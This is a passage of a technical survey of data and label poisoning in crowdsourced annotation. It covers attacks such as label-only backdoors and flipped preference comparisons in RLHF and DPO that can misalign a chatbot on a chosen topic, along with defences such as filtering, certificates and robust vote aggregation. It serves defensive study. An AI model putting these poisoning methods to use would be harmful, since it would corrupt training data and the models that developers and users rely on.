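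Suppose the adversary wants the trained model to fail on one particular test input. Let μ be the average loss on that input without an attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, and V its variance over random training sets. The attack raises the average loss by at least

pV / (1 + pμ − p)

If the model would misclassify the input 20% of the time without tampering, V is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and tampering with 5% of examples raises the failure rate by at least 0.8 percentage points. With p = 0.5, the rate rises by at least 13 points. An adversary that only wants to raise the general error rate has less success. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that p-tampering can't prevent learning when some available rule fits the clean data perfectly.

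These numbers don't measure the harm from hostile votes, which work by producing wrong labels, but the adversary's access matters in both settings. When Mahloujifar and colleagues let the adversary choose up to a fraction p of the examples, whether learning remained possible depended on when it chose. An adversary that sees the honest example before deciding whether to replace it can make learning impossible in some cases, even though every label is correct. Similarly, in the voting example, the adversary gained more by voting after seeing the other votes than by voting blind.

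In a weaker version, p-resetting, the adversary can only discard an example and have a new one drawn at random. Some labelling tools let annotators skip items or mark them as unusable. If the requester replaces those items, an annotator has something close to this power and could influence the data without casting a wrong vote. Gold questions would not reveal this, but a record of who skipped which items might.

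### Write access and flipping budget

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi measured how an adversary's write access (k, the share of labels it can reach) and flipping budget (b, the share of those it may flip) affect a trained model. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on small images of digits and objects. On each pass through the data, the adversary saw the current model and flipped the labels that would push the next update furthest in the wrong direction.

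With two classes, flipping 0.1% of labels per pass reduced accuracy by about 6%, and flipping up to 25% could hold the model at the level of random guessing. With ten classes, flipping 5% reduced accuracy by 10% to 19%. When k was small, changing b made no difference. Wide access helped the adversary more than a large flipping budget. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi explain that each update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so an adversary that can reach more inputs can push the model in more directions.

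In a voting attack, write access (k) corresponds to the share of items whose labels the adversary could decide, and the flipping budget (b) to the share of those it does decide. An adversary that can place its 2,500 votes anywhere has access to all 10,000 items and can flip 833 of them, so k is 100% and b is about 8%. Under random assignment, it may corrupt hundreds of labels but has little control over which ones, so a count of wrong labels could understate the advantage of free choice. Flipping only a small share of the accessible items also helps disguise the adversary's accounts, since they vote correctly on everything else.

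The percentages don't convert directly into votes. Corrupting an additional 5% of labels in the 10,000-item example would take about 3,380 votes under random assignment, 1,590 with free choice of items and 625 when voting last. But those votes would set the wrong labels once, before training. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's adversary received a new random set of labels at each of 200 passes, and its earlier flips were reset to the correct labels. At 0.1% per pass, it could have flipped up to 20% of the dataset over the whole run, and it could see the current model each time. An annotator who votes before training can't adapt to the model, so the 6% loss probably overstates the damage from the same share of fixed wrong labels.

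## What corrupted labels do to the trained model

Many wrong labels can do a model almost no harm if they are scattered. If the same number share a pattern, the model learns that pattern and can fail completely on certain inputs.

### Scattered and concentrated errors

In the earlier example with 10,000 items, about 930 final labels were wrong when an adversary held 5% of the votes and the platform assigned items at random. Suppose those items form 100 groups of 100 similar items, and the model learns to predict the more common label in each group. If the errors are spread evenly, each group has about nine, and the model still predicts every group correctly. The model is wrong on 18% of inputs if the same errors are concentrated in 18 groups, with just over 50 in each.

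Errors in a rare class are also concentrated, and they barely change overall accuracy. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports that relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training labels, made an acoustic classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks were about 3% of the training data, so the attack changed roughly a sixth of their labels. If the test data has the same mix, misclassifying every truck can lower overall accuracy by at most 3 points, which ordinary variation between training runs can hide. A requester who checks accuracy for each class would see the failure.

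If each item gets three votes, two accounts that can choose their items could corrupt 48 labels with only 48 votes each.

### Backdoors planted through labels alone

A backdoored model works normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern laid over a photograph, and then gives the label the adversary wants. Adversaries usually plant a backdoor by putting the trigger into some training images and relabeling them. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that changing labels is enough, without altering any training image. They mention two earlier label-only backdoors, but one applies to images with several labels each and the other lets the adversary design the trigger. Theirs was, to their knowledge, the first to work for a trigger fixed in advance.

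Their adversary can change any labels it chooses, up to a set number, and in the main experiments it knows the training images and the type of model. It first trains backdoored models in the usual way. It then looks for labels on the clean images that would push a new model's training in the same direction. The images it relabels don't visibly resemble the trigger.

The main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The goal was to make the model classify truck images with a faint wave pattern as deer. The table, from the appendix of *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, gives the share of these images that the model classified as deer.

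| How the adversary chose the labels | 500 changed (1%) | 1,000 changed (2%) | 1,500 changed (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised over the whole dataset | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Optimised over a random 40% of it | 45.2% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Optimised over a random 20% of it | 10.9% | 15.7% | 21.8% |
| Random trucks relabelled as deer | 7.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary images was nearly the same in every row. With 1,000 changed labels it was about 91%, down from 92.4% with clean labels, so a requester who checked only accuracy could not tell a nearly perfect backdoor from a weak one. Relabelling 5,000 random trucks also succeeded 94.9% of the time, but 5,000 is every truck in the training set, so the model never learned to recognise trucks and its accuracy fell to 83%.

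The attack's success rate depends heavily on the trigger and the model. With a patch in each corner of the image, changing 300 labels gave a 95.3% success rate, while a trigger of three altered pixels reached 29.9% with 1,500 changed labels. On a larger network, VGG-19, the wave pattern reached 69.5% with 1,500. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) repeated the wave-pattern attack with 1,500 changed labels and got 99.7%. Their patch attack reached 32.4%, though they put the patch in one corner instead of all four.

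### When some of the flips fail

In these experiments, every intended label flip succeeds. An adversary who works through votes will fail to flip some labels, and none of the works discussed here tests a backdoor under that condition. The published figures still allow a rough estimate of the effect.

Having ten classes makes each flip harder, because honest annotators rarely mistake a truck for a deer. If one of three votes is hostile, honest annotators are right 80% of the time and ties are broken at random, the adversary's label wins 36% of the time with two classes. With ten classes, if no honest annotator ever votes "deer", the final label is "deer" at most 12% of the time. An adversary targeting 1,500 images would then flip at most 180, and even the 150 best-chosen flips produced a success rate of only 12.4%.

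With two hostile votes out of five, the chance rises to about 30%, which gives roughly 440 flips. The best 500 flips produced 87.2%, but these would probably produce less, because chance would decide which of the 1,500 attempted flips succeed, and Jha and colleagues found that the highest-ranked images make a much stronger attack than randomly chosen ones. The crowd's honest mistakes would also add wrong labels that the experiments didn't include. A vote therefore seems likely to weaken this attack and make it harder to carry out, but not to rule it out.

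Random assignment may be the better protection. In the 10,000-item example, an adversary with 5% of the votes reached only 23% of the items. The nearest row in the table is for an adversary who worked with 20% of the images. In that case, the optimised attack did no better than relabelling random trucks, even though every flip succeeded.

Dey and Islam come closest to testing an attack in which some label flips fail, because they deleted some of the corrupted labels before training. In one experiment, against an adversary that had adapted to their method, they compared filters that caught 28% and 45% of the flips. The attack succeeded 24.2% and 22.2% of the time, respectively, a difference too small to confirm with three training runs. Without a filter, the success rate was only 4 or 5 points higher, so removing a good part of the flips made little difference. But a failed flip, unlike a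 deleted one, leaves a correctly labelled image in the training data, which works against the backdoor.

A requester who trains on vote shares instead of hard labels may lose all the protection of majority voting. Jha and colleagues also tested labels that mixed the truth with the adversary's choice. When the truth had a weight of 0.8, the wave-pattern attack still succeeded 99% of the time on the smaller of their two ResNet models and 57% on the larger. Vote shares would have the same mixture if every image had one hostile vote and four correct ones, yet those hostile votes would not change any label decided by majority. At a weight of 0.9, equivalent to one hostile vote in ten, success fell to 29% and 4%. The comparison assumes an adversary with a vote on every image, which few adversaries could get.

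### Changing a single prediction

An adversary may care about only one input, such as its own loan application. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) asked how many training labels such an adversary must change to get the answer it wants from a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The adversary knows that the model is linear but not how the requester trains it.

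In the most striking example, after two label changes in a training set of about 1,400, *some* linear classifier fits all the new labels and classifies a handwritten 0 as a 4. Two is the smallest number of changes for which such a classifier exists, but training may well produce a different one.

Gupta and colleagues prove that finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in general, and they compute bounds instead. They then change the labels identified in computing the upper bound, retrain the model, and check how often it gives the wanted answer.

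| Dataset | Training labels | Average number changed | Share changed | Wanted answer after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,404 | 11 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letters | 1,335 | 38 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Clothing images | 10,800 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
| Tweets (word counts) | 18,000 | 4,256 | 23.6% | nearly 100% |

When a handful of label changes looked sufficient, they usually failed to change the retrained model's answer. The attack had to change a large share of the labels in the cases where it nearly always worked. Knowing the model helps the adversary. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues used an older method that relies on such knowledge. It changed an average of 67 out of 6,920 labels on a set of film-review sentences and produced the answer the adversary wanted 61% of the time.

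The guaranteed minimum gives a requester little assurance, because it averaged less than one label on 11 of the 15 datasets. On those datasets, the method couldn't rule out that changing one label would be enough, though it didn't show that it would be.

These attacks require changing the labels of specific items, so an adversary in a crowd would need either a majority of the votes on nearly all of those items or access to the stored labels.

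### Preference labels for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model on annotators' comparisons of chatbot answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips that step and adjusts the language model itself to make it more likely to give the preferred answers.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) works out what one flipped comparison does to DPO. Let z measure how much more strongly the model favours the first answer over the second than it did before this training. The label o is +1 if the annotator preferred the first answer and −1 otherwise, and the comparison adds −log σ(oz) to the training loss, where σ is the logistic function. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model, is −σ(−z)∇z for the first label and σ(z)∇z for the second. Because σ(z) and σ(−z) always add up to 1, flipping the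 label from the first to the second changes the gradient by exactly

∇z

In a log-linear model, where an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, ∇z is a constant times the difference between the two answers' features. Because ∇z stays the same throughout training, an adversary can calculate each flip's effect in advance and choose flips whose effects add up.

This also shows why random errors only partly cancel. A hundred flips that push in unrelated directions have about ten times the effect of one, because random steps accumulate with the square root of their number, whereas a hundred that push in the same direction have a hundred times the effect. In practice, random flips aren't fully unrelated, since each contradicts an honest preference. Together they weaken what the model learns from honest annotators, but they don't steer it in any particular direction.

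For language models in general, the change still equals ∇z, but ∇z shifts as the model trains, so the effect is harder to plan. The theorem therefore doesn't give the number of flips that would noticeably change a large chatbot.

An adversary might want to change the model's behavior on only one topic. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a compromised training platform that finds the comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of them, so that the reward model learns the wrong preferences for that topic. The platform is the compromised tool listed earlier among the access routes. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies an adversary that adds its own comparisons, and leaves label flipping to future work.

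Both flipping attacks change final labels directly, which fits pipelines that collect one vote per comparison, where each hostile vote becomes the final label. Suppose 10,000 comparisons get one vote each, honest annotators are right 80% of the time, and an adversary casts 500 randomly chosen votes, all wrong. This adds 400 wrong labels, because honest annotators would have got the other 100 wrong anyway. If each comparison instead got five votes and the majority decided, the same 500 hostile votes would add only about 63 wrong labels. An annotator can also target a topic by recognising it from the prompt, lying on those comparisons and voting honestly on the rest.

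Honest disagreement among annotators would make a few hundred hostile votes hard to spot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators from preference data, which nobody had attacked, changed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. When a routine choice about whom to include changes that many labels, a requester has no settled set of right answers to check votes against.

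### Training on labels that may be wrong

A requester who can't trust every label can try to remove the bad ones or train the model in a way that depends less on any single label.

Removing bad labels requires a way to recognise them, and a model trained on those labels is poorly suited to the task. Dey and Islam tested this by checking whether each image's label agreed with the labels of the images most similar to it. When they measured similarity with the backdoored model's own internal features, the check separated flipped from correct labels barely better than chance, scoring 0.546 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With features from a public image model that had not been trained on the labels, the same check scored 0.967. The backdoored model had learned to represent the mislabelled images as similar to members of their new class.

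They then used a related check, which compares each image with the average of each class, to delete suspicious images before training. On trucks relabelled as deer, this deleted 6% of the data and cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. SPECTRE, the defence that Jha and colleagues recommend, cut it to 1% but deleted 20% of every class. On dogs relabelled as cats, about a quarter of triggered dogs were still classified as cats after the class-average check, and about half after SPECTRE.

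Dogs and cats are harder because some dogs could be labelled "cat" without standing out among their neighbours. Dey and Islam counted 265 such dogs and no trucks that could pass for deer. Honest annotators probably make mistakes on these ambiguous images too, so the flips that are hardest to detect may be the easiest to get through a vote. The class-average check caught only 1.4% of the flips made by an adversary that knew the check and exploited this ambiguity. A cruder count of disagreeing neighbours caught 58.5% of the same flips.

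Choosing training data by difficulty can increase the damage from wrong labels. Many methods save computing time by favouring the examples a model gets most wrong, but these are often mislabelled. In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) gave 10% of CIFAR-10 images random wrong labels and kept a quarter of the data. A model trained on a random quarter reached 81.8% accuracy, while one trained on the "most informative" quarter reached 27.5%.

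Their alternative briefly trains a few separate models and ranks the examples by difficulty for each. A mislabelled example tends to be hard for all of them, while a useful borderline one is hard for some and easy for others. Keeping these borderline examples beat random selection by up to 11.3 points when labels were corrupted. The method assumes that wrong labels look wrong to a partly trained model. Horváth and colleagues found that this held for random flips and real annotators' mistakes, but an adversary could violate it by flipping labels only where the wrong label is plausible.

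*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) presents FLORAL, a method that keeps all the data and trains a support vector machine against a simulated adversary. A support vector machine is a classifier whose decision boundary depends on a limited number of influential examples. In each round, the simulated adversary flips the labels of a random few of the most influential examples, and the model adjusts to the result. Bal and colleagues report that as the number of flips grew, FLORAL stayed more accurate than other robust methods and than RoBERTa, a language model they trained on the same kind of corrupted labels. They designed FLORAL against attacks that lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, so these results don't show that it would stop a backdoor.

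### Certificates count labels, not annotators

The defences above work in experiments, but a cleverer adversary may defeat them. A certificate gives a stronger guarantee, because it is a proof that the model's prediction for a given input would stay the same if an adversary changed any r of the training labels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) introduced such certificates for linear classifiers. The method is based on how a classifier's prediction varies when many of its training labels are changed at random. If the prediction rarely varies, an adversary can't overturn it by changing a few labels deliberately.

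A later approach splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each flipped label can affect only one model. If 80 of 100 models vote for one label and 20 for another, an adversary has to change the votes of at least 30 models to produce a tie, which requires flipping at least 30 training labels.

That count assumes the worst case, in which a single flip can change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many flips each model can withstand. Suppose ten models agree unanimously, ties favour their answer and it takes 21 flips to change any one of them. The older method certifies 5 flips. The newer one certifies 125, because the adversary must change six models, which takes 126 flips. On CIFAR-10,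 the newer method with ten parts certified up to 26.5% more flips for the median test image than the older method with 1,000 parts. The main results are for infinitely wide neural networks, a mathematical idealisation that makes the calculation exact.

Other work extends these guarantees to new settings. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers models that learn from networks of linked items. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) limits how much any K flipped comparisons can change DPO training. This is weaker than guaranteeing that the chatbot's answers won't change.

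All of these guarantees are stated in terms of the number of corrupted labels, but an adversary with a single account can affect hundreds of labels. In the company-reviews dataset, the average account voted on 235 items. If each item had only one vote, one such account could change 235 labels if it were hostile, far more than either 30 or 125.

A requester can restate the guarantee in terms of accounts. If no account may label more than L items, then m accounts can change at most m × L final labels, so a certificate for r changed labels covers r/L accounts, rounded down. A certificate for 125 changed labels covers no accounts at L = 235, but six at L = 20. This conversion is valid for majority vote and fixed weights, but not for Dawid-Skene, where an account can change labels on items it never voted on.

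With several votes per item, the limit is too pessimistic, because one account can't change most of the labels it votes on. A requester who has kept the individual votes can count the items on which an account's vote could have changed the result. With five votes per item and honest accuracy of 0.8, the other four votes tie on about 15% of items, so an account with 235 votes could decide about 36 labels, which a certificate for 125 flips covers. The requester also has to do this count for groups of accounts, because two hostile votes together can overturn a label that neither could overturn alone.

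When each item has only one vote, the requester could instead divide the data by account, so that all of an account's labels go to the same model. A hostile account would then reach only one of the 100 models, and the 80 to 20 majority would hold against any 29 hostile accounts, however many items each had labelled. The newer certificates would add little, since an account with hundreds of labels in one model's training data could probably change that model's vote anyway. Each model would also learn from only a few people's judgements. The guarantee would still be limited by the number of hostile accounts, not people, so one person with 30 accounts could break it.

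## Aggregation rules that limit a hostile minority

An aggregation rule can limit the damage from hostile votes only if honest annotators outnumber hostile ones or the requester has information beyond the votes. In the table below, five annotators vote on six items. The last two columns give two possible sets of true labels, one for each guess about who is honest.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | True labels if A and B are honest | True labels if C, D and E are honest |
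|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If A and B are honest, they got six and four items right, while C, D and E got none, one and two. Reversing every label changes the scores to zero and two for A and B, and six, five and four for the others. Both explanations fit the votes equally well. If B is right two-thirds of the time, B's six votes have a probability of (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)² = 2.2%. The probability is the same if the labels are reversed and B is wrong two-thirds of the time. Dawid-Skene has the same problem with its two error rates. If each annotator's α becomes 1 − β, β becomes 1 − α, p becomes 1 − p and the labels are reversed, every vote is as likely as before. More votes from the same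 people don't help, because they fit both explanations too.

Most rules decide by assuming that annotators are usually right, which here favours C, D and E. That choice is wrong if one party runs all three accounts. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) mentions that such an assumption can also be justified by defining the true label as whatever most of the crowd agrees on. This definition may be reasonable for questions of taste, but it makes any label that a hostile majority agrees on correct.

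Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, point out that hostile accounts can behave exactly like an honest crowd rating a shuffled list of the items, rather than reversing the labels. If two-thirds of the accounts are hostile, they can form two such groups, each as large and as consistent as the honest one. It is then impossible to tell from the votes alone which of the three groups is honest.

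### Eight rules, four kinds of attack

While honest annotators are in the majority, the choice of rule matters. Tahmasebian and colleagues added simulated hostile accounts to the product pairs (3 votes each) and the company reviews (20 votes each) and compared eight rules:

| Rule | How it treats annotators |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Counts everyone equally |
| MV-Soft and MV-Hard | Penalise annotators for disagreements, then take a majority vote |
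| PM and KOS | Estimate one reliability per annotator |
| Dawid-Skene and BCC | Estimate separate error rates for each true label |
| LAA-S | Feeds the votes on an item into a neural network, which outputs a label |

**General sabotage.** When hostile accounts lied on every item, majority vote at first lost accuracy almost in proportion to their number. PM, KOS, Dawid-Skene and BCC were more accurate than majority vote while there were few hostile accounts, but fell to zero accuracy once these made up more than 40% to 50% of the crowd. Since guessing would have been right half the time, zero accuracy would be consistent with these rules producing reversed labels.

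Across the full range of 0 to 50% hostile accounts, Dawid-Skene scored highest on the product pairs, with 42.9 against 34.8 for majority vote. On the reviews, all eight rules scored between 32.9 and 35.0. Each score is the area under an accuracy curve. Some published scores for a narrower range seem higher than a perfect rule could reach, so the order of the scores is more informative than their size.

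*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) reports a similar experiment with 40 ordinary annotators, 5 experts and up to 40 hostile accounts. A weighted majority vote did worse than a plain one when about 30% or more of the crowd was hostile. The probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until the hostile share reached about 35%, but their results varied more and more from run to run. A requester runs a labelling job only once, so a good average over many runs gives limited assurance that the job's labels will be accurate.

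**Disguise.** Tahmasebian and colleagues let the hostile accounts answer some items correctly. Under majority vote, this only helped the requester. Under the rules that estimate reliability, a small share of correct answers lowered accuracy because the rules no longer identified the accounts as hostile, but accuracy recovered as that share grew. The most damaging share varied with the rule and the dataset, so an adversary couldn't easily find it. In synthetic crowds with 20% hostile accounts, more votes per item made the attack less effective, while the number of items per account made no significant difference.

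The ranking of methods changed when the hostile accounts lied only about a fixed set of targets (20% of the product pairs or 10% of the reviews) and told the truth about everything else. Dawid-Skene and BCC protected the targets worst, while LAA-S and MV-Soft protected them best. Overall accuracy rose as more hostile accounts joined, because most of their votes were correct, so a requester who watched only that measure would have concluded that the labels were getting better. Dawid-Skene and BCC recovered somewhat when the adversary chose a larger set of targets, since accounts that lie more often are easier to recognise.

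**Attacks tuned to the rule.** In the optimised attacks, the adversary knew the rule and saw every honest vote. All eight rules lost accuracy quickly and reached zero at a much smaller share of hostile accounts than before. LAA-S did slightly better, but this may be partly because the attack on it was weaker. Tahmasebian and colleagues adapted the attack from one designed for Dawid-Skene, and for LAA-S they left out the part that rewards disguise. When the adversary had few accounts and targeted only 1% of the pairs or 0.5% of the reviews, the optimised attack did less damage than simple lying, probably because the adversary gave up some damage to stay hidden.

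LAA-S performed best overall. It did worse than Dawid-Skene only against general sabotage of the product pairs, which had just three votes per item. But the evidence comes from two real datasets with two labels each, and a requester can't easily see why a neural network produced a particular label.

### Penalties on contested items

*Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2014) introduced the penalties used in MV-Soft and MV-Hard. Both penalties apply only to items on which annotators disagree. For each label given to such an item, the soft penalty divides one unit equally among the annotators who chose that label. If four annotators vote one way and one the other, the lone voter gets a penalty of 1 and the others get ¼ each. Annotators with high average penalties lose their influence. However, when three hostile accounts outvote two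 honest annotators on an item, each honest annotator gets a penalty of ½ and each hostile account only ⅓.

The hard penalty avoids this problem. For each item, it assigns each side's whole unit of penalty to one of that side's voters, and it spreads these penalties as evenly as possible over the crowd. Suppose three accounts lie together about 60 items and nobody else votes for the false labels. The three accounts receive 60 units in total, or 20 each, even if they win every vote. If 60 honest annotators share the votes on the other side, they receive about one unit each. Accounts that concentrate on the same contested items therefore stand out.

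Tahmasebian and colleagues attribute MV-Soft's good results to its ability to penalise hostile accounts that form the majority on a contested item. That explanation seems to fit the hard penalty better, so the reason for MV-Soft's success remains unclear.

The penalties track reliability when there are no adversaries, every annotator labels the same number of items, and every item gets the same number of votes. A requester who filters by them then removes only unreliable annotators. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2017), by the same three researchers, extends the guarantees to hostile accounts, including some that choose the most damaging votes they can. These guarantees assume an honest majority.

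### Reliability from pairwise agreement

Other rules begin with how often each pair of annotators agrees. Take two labels and annotators who err independently, each with the same accuracy a on every item. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong. Write x for 2a − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Then

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = x₁x₂

Call the left-hand side c₁₂. With three annotators, the requester can solve for each accuracy without knowing any true label:

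x₁² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose the agreement rates are 74% for annotators 1 and 2, 66% for 1 and 3, and 62% for 2 and 3. The values of c are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so x₁² is 0.64 and x₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. This means annotator 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The 10% answer is the same reversal as in the vote table, and only the assumption that most annotators are usually right excludes it.

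Collusion can make the formula give different accuracies for the same account, depending on which annotators the requester compares it with. For example, two hostile accounts might always vote alike and be right 80% of the time. If the requester compares one of them with annotators 1 and 2, who are right 90% and 80% of the time, the formula gives the correct accuracy of 80%. If the requester instead compares it with annotator 1 and its hostile partner, the formula gives 100%, because the two hostile accounts always agree.

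*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) shows how to estimate annotators' error rates when almost half of them are hostile and collude perfectly. The estimates approach the true values as the data grows. However, the method requires each honest annotator to be equally accurate on every item, and real items vary in difficulty.

In *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, Ma and Olshevsky (2020) treat the values of c as a table with one row and one column per annotator. If everyone were honest, the table would be "rank one", meaning that it would follow from a single list of x values. Hostile accounts corrupt some entries, and others are missing because many pairs share no items. The algorithm estimates the list by improving some x values while holding the others fixed, and discards extreme values as it goes. In the example,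 annotators 2 and 3 both imply that x₁ is 0.8 (0.48/0.6 and 0.32/0.4). A hostile account whose x looks like 1 implies 0.48, so the algorithm can discard that value. They prove exactly when this method recovers the list, and show that it is optimal when the observed entries are a random selection.

A correct estimate of a hostile account's accuracy doesn't show which of its votes are lies, so each of the two accounts above would still get the weight of an honest annotator with an accuracy of 0.8. To protect the items these accounts target, the requester has to notice that they agree too often and discount them together.

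Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, look for such groups directly. They use the full Dawid-Skene model, so annotators can have different error rates for different labels. With K labels, the agreement rates among honest annotators then follow from K² numbers per annotator. The method works as follows:

1. Measure the agreement rate of every pair that shares items.
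2. Split the table of rates into a part with this simple structure and a remainder for isolated oddities.
3. Divide the annotators into two groups, so that each person's pattern of agreement is a combination of other patterns in the same group.
4. Treat the larger group as honest, or the one that contains an annotator whom the requester trusts.
5. Combine the suspected group's votes into a single vote per item, and run Dawid-Skene on that vote and the honest group's votes.

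With a trusted annotator, the method can in principle handle a hostile majority if there are more than K² honest annotators, where K is the number of labels. Two labels require more than 4 honest annotators, and ten labels require more than 100.

In the main simulation, 60 annotators labelled 5,000 items with three possible labels, and the hostile accounts all gave the same wrong answer on half of the items. When these accounts answered honestly on the other half, Dawid-Skene's accuracy quickly fell to 50% as their number grew. The new method with one trusted annotator performed best for most proportions of hostile accounts and identified these accounts almost perfectly. It also usually performed best on six real datasets with added hostile accounts, although its accuracy dipped on some of them when only 10% of accounts were hostile.

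These tests made detection easier, because the hostile accounts lied about at least half of the items on the real datasets. When simulated accounts made ordinary-looking mistakes and lied together about only a small share of items, the method put all accounts in one group and missed the hostile ones. The method also assumes that hostile accounts ignore the honest votes, whereas the attacks by Miao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues require access to those votes. Traganitis and Giannakis leave a theoretical analysis and more advanced adversaries to future work.

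Small amounts of collusion are hard to find with any method based on agreement. Two independent annotators with accuracy 0.8 agree 68% of the time. If they also lie together about 2% of their shared items, their agreement rises to 68.6%. They would need to share more than 5,000 items for that difference to equal even one standard error. In the earlier 10,000-item example, two accounts with 250 random items each share about six.

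### A few labels from a trusted rater

Steinhardt and colleagues show that a requester who personally rates a small number of items can get good results even when most annotators are hostile. In their setting, annotators rate the quality of items, and the requester wants the best share β of them. At least a share α of the annotators are reliable, and α can be well below one half.

Reliable annotators roughly agree on which items are best, so they form a cluster containing at least a share α of the crowd. At most 1/α separate clusters of that size can exist. If a third of the crowd is reliable, the requester has at most three clusters to choose from, and can use a few ratings of randomly chosen items to identify the reliable one. Finding the clusters is hard because two annotators in a large crowd rarely rate the same item. The algorithm therefore estimates which items each annotator would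 have put in their top group, and favours solutions in which many annotators have the same top group.

With 99% probability, the average quality of the chosen items is at most ε below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1, if each annotator rates on the order of

1 / (β α³ ε⁴)

items and the requester rates on the order of

log(1/(αβε)) / (β ε²)

Neither number grows with the size of the crowd when there are as many items as annotators, but both are large. For α = ⅓, β = ½ and ε = 0.1, and leaving out unknown constants, each annotator would rate 540,000 items and the requester about 800. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the annotators' share is probably not optimal. The theorem is best read as a proof that a hostile majority doesn't make the problem hopeless, rather than as a guide to how many ratings a project would need.

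The requester has to rate items after the crowd does. If hostile accounts knew which items the requester would check, they could rate those honestly and lie about the rest.

Even with this help, lies about a few chosen items are hard to catch. If a hostile cluster disagrees with the honest one on 20% of items, 20 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one disagreement. If it disagrees on only 0.5%, the requester needs about 600 checks for a 95% chance. The theorem doesn't rule out such lies, because it guarantees only that average quality will be within ε of the best.

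### Numeric labels

Some labels are numbers, such as how much surprise a text expresses on a scale from −100 to 100. A hostile annotator can then shift the result a little without having to win a vote. Fang and colleagues attacked two rules for such data. One of them, CRH, alternates between computing each item's value as a weighted average and giving each annotator the weight

log(total squared distance of all annotators ÷ squared distance of this annotator)

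where the distances run from people's answers to the current averages.

The attack repeatedly adjusts the hostile answers to shift the results for the chosen items as far as possible, recomputing the weights each time. It keeps each answer within the range that honest annotators gave, so a simple check for outliers finds nothing. When the attack can't shift an item's result much, the hostile accounts answer that item normally, which raises their weight on the other items. On average, the hostile accounts ended up with more weight than honest annotators.

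Fang and colleagues measure error as the squared distance from the value the rule gave before the attack. On 60 targeted texts, hostile accounts making up 10% of the crowd raised the error under CRH to 93.69, a shift of about 10 points on the 200-point scale. Each text had roughly one hostile answer and ten honest ones.

Their first defence sorts the answers to each item, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of these averages. If eight honest annotators answer 20, 22, 24 and so on up to 34, and two hostile ones answer 100, the plain average is 41.6, compared with 27 for the honest answers alone. With equal weights, five groups of two have averages of 21, 25, 29, 33 and 100, and their median is 29. If five of the ten answers are 100 and the honest ones run from 20 to 28, the middle group contains 28 and 100, and the result is 64.

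The other defence measures how much the results would change without each annotator, removes those with the most influence and runs CRH on the rest. It left smaller errors than the group median in the tests, but the comparison was unfair because this defence requires the requester to know that an attack is under way and how many accounts are hostile. Both defences reduced the error substantially but weakened as the hostile share grew. With 30% hostile accounts, the group median still left an error of 14.57 on temperature forecasts, a shift of nearly 4 degrees.

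Fang and colleagues planned these attacks for CRH and the other undefended rule, so the results don't show what an adversary who knew about the defences could do. The hostile accounts in the tests by Traganitis and Giannakis also used a fixed strategy. But Tahmasebian and colleagues tuned their optimised attack to each rule, and the differences between rules nearly disappeared under that attack.

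### The worst case

Guo and Kong compare each aggregation rule with an ideal one that uses only the honest votes and knows how honest errors are correlated. The difference in expected error is the rule's regret. They look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, so they don't have to guess what the adversary will do. Their adversary knows the true label, sees all n votes and controls k of them.

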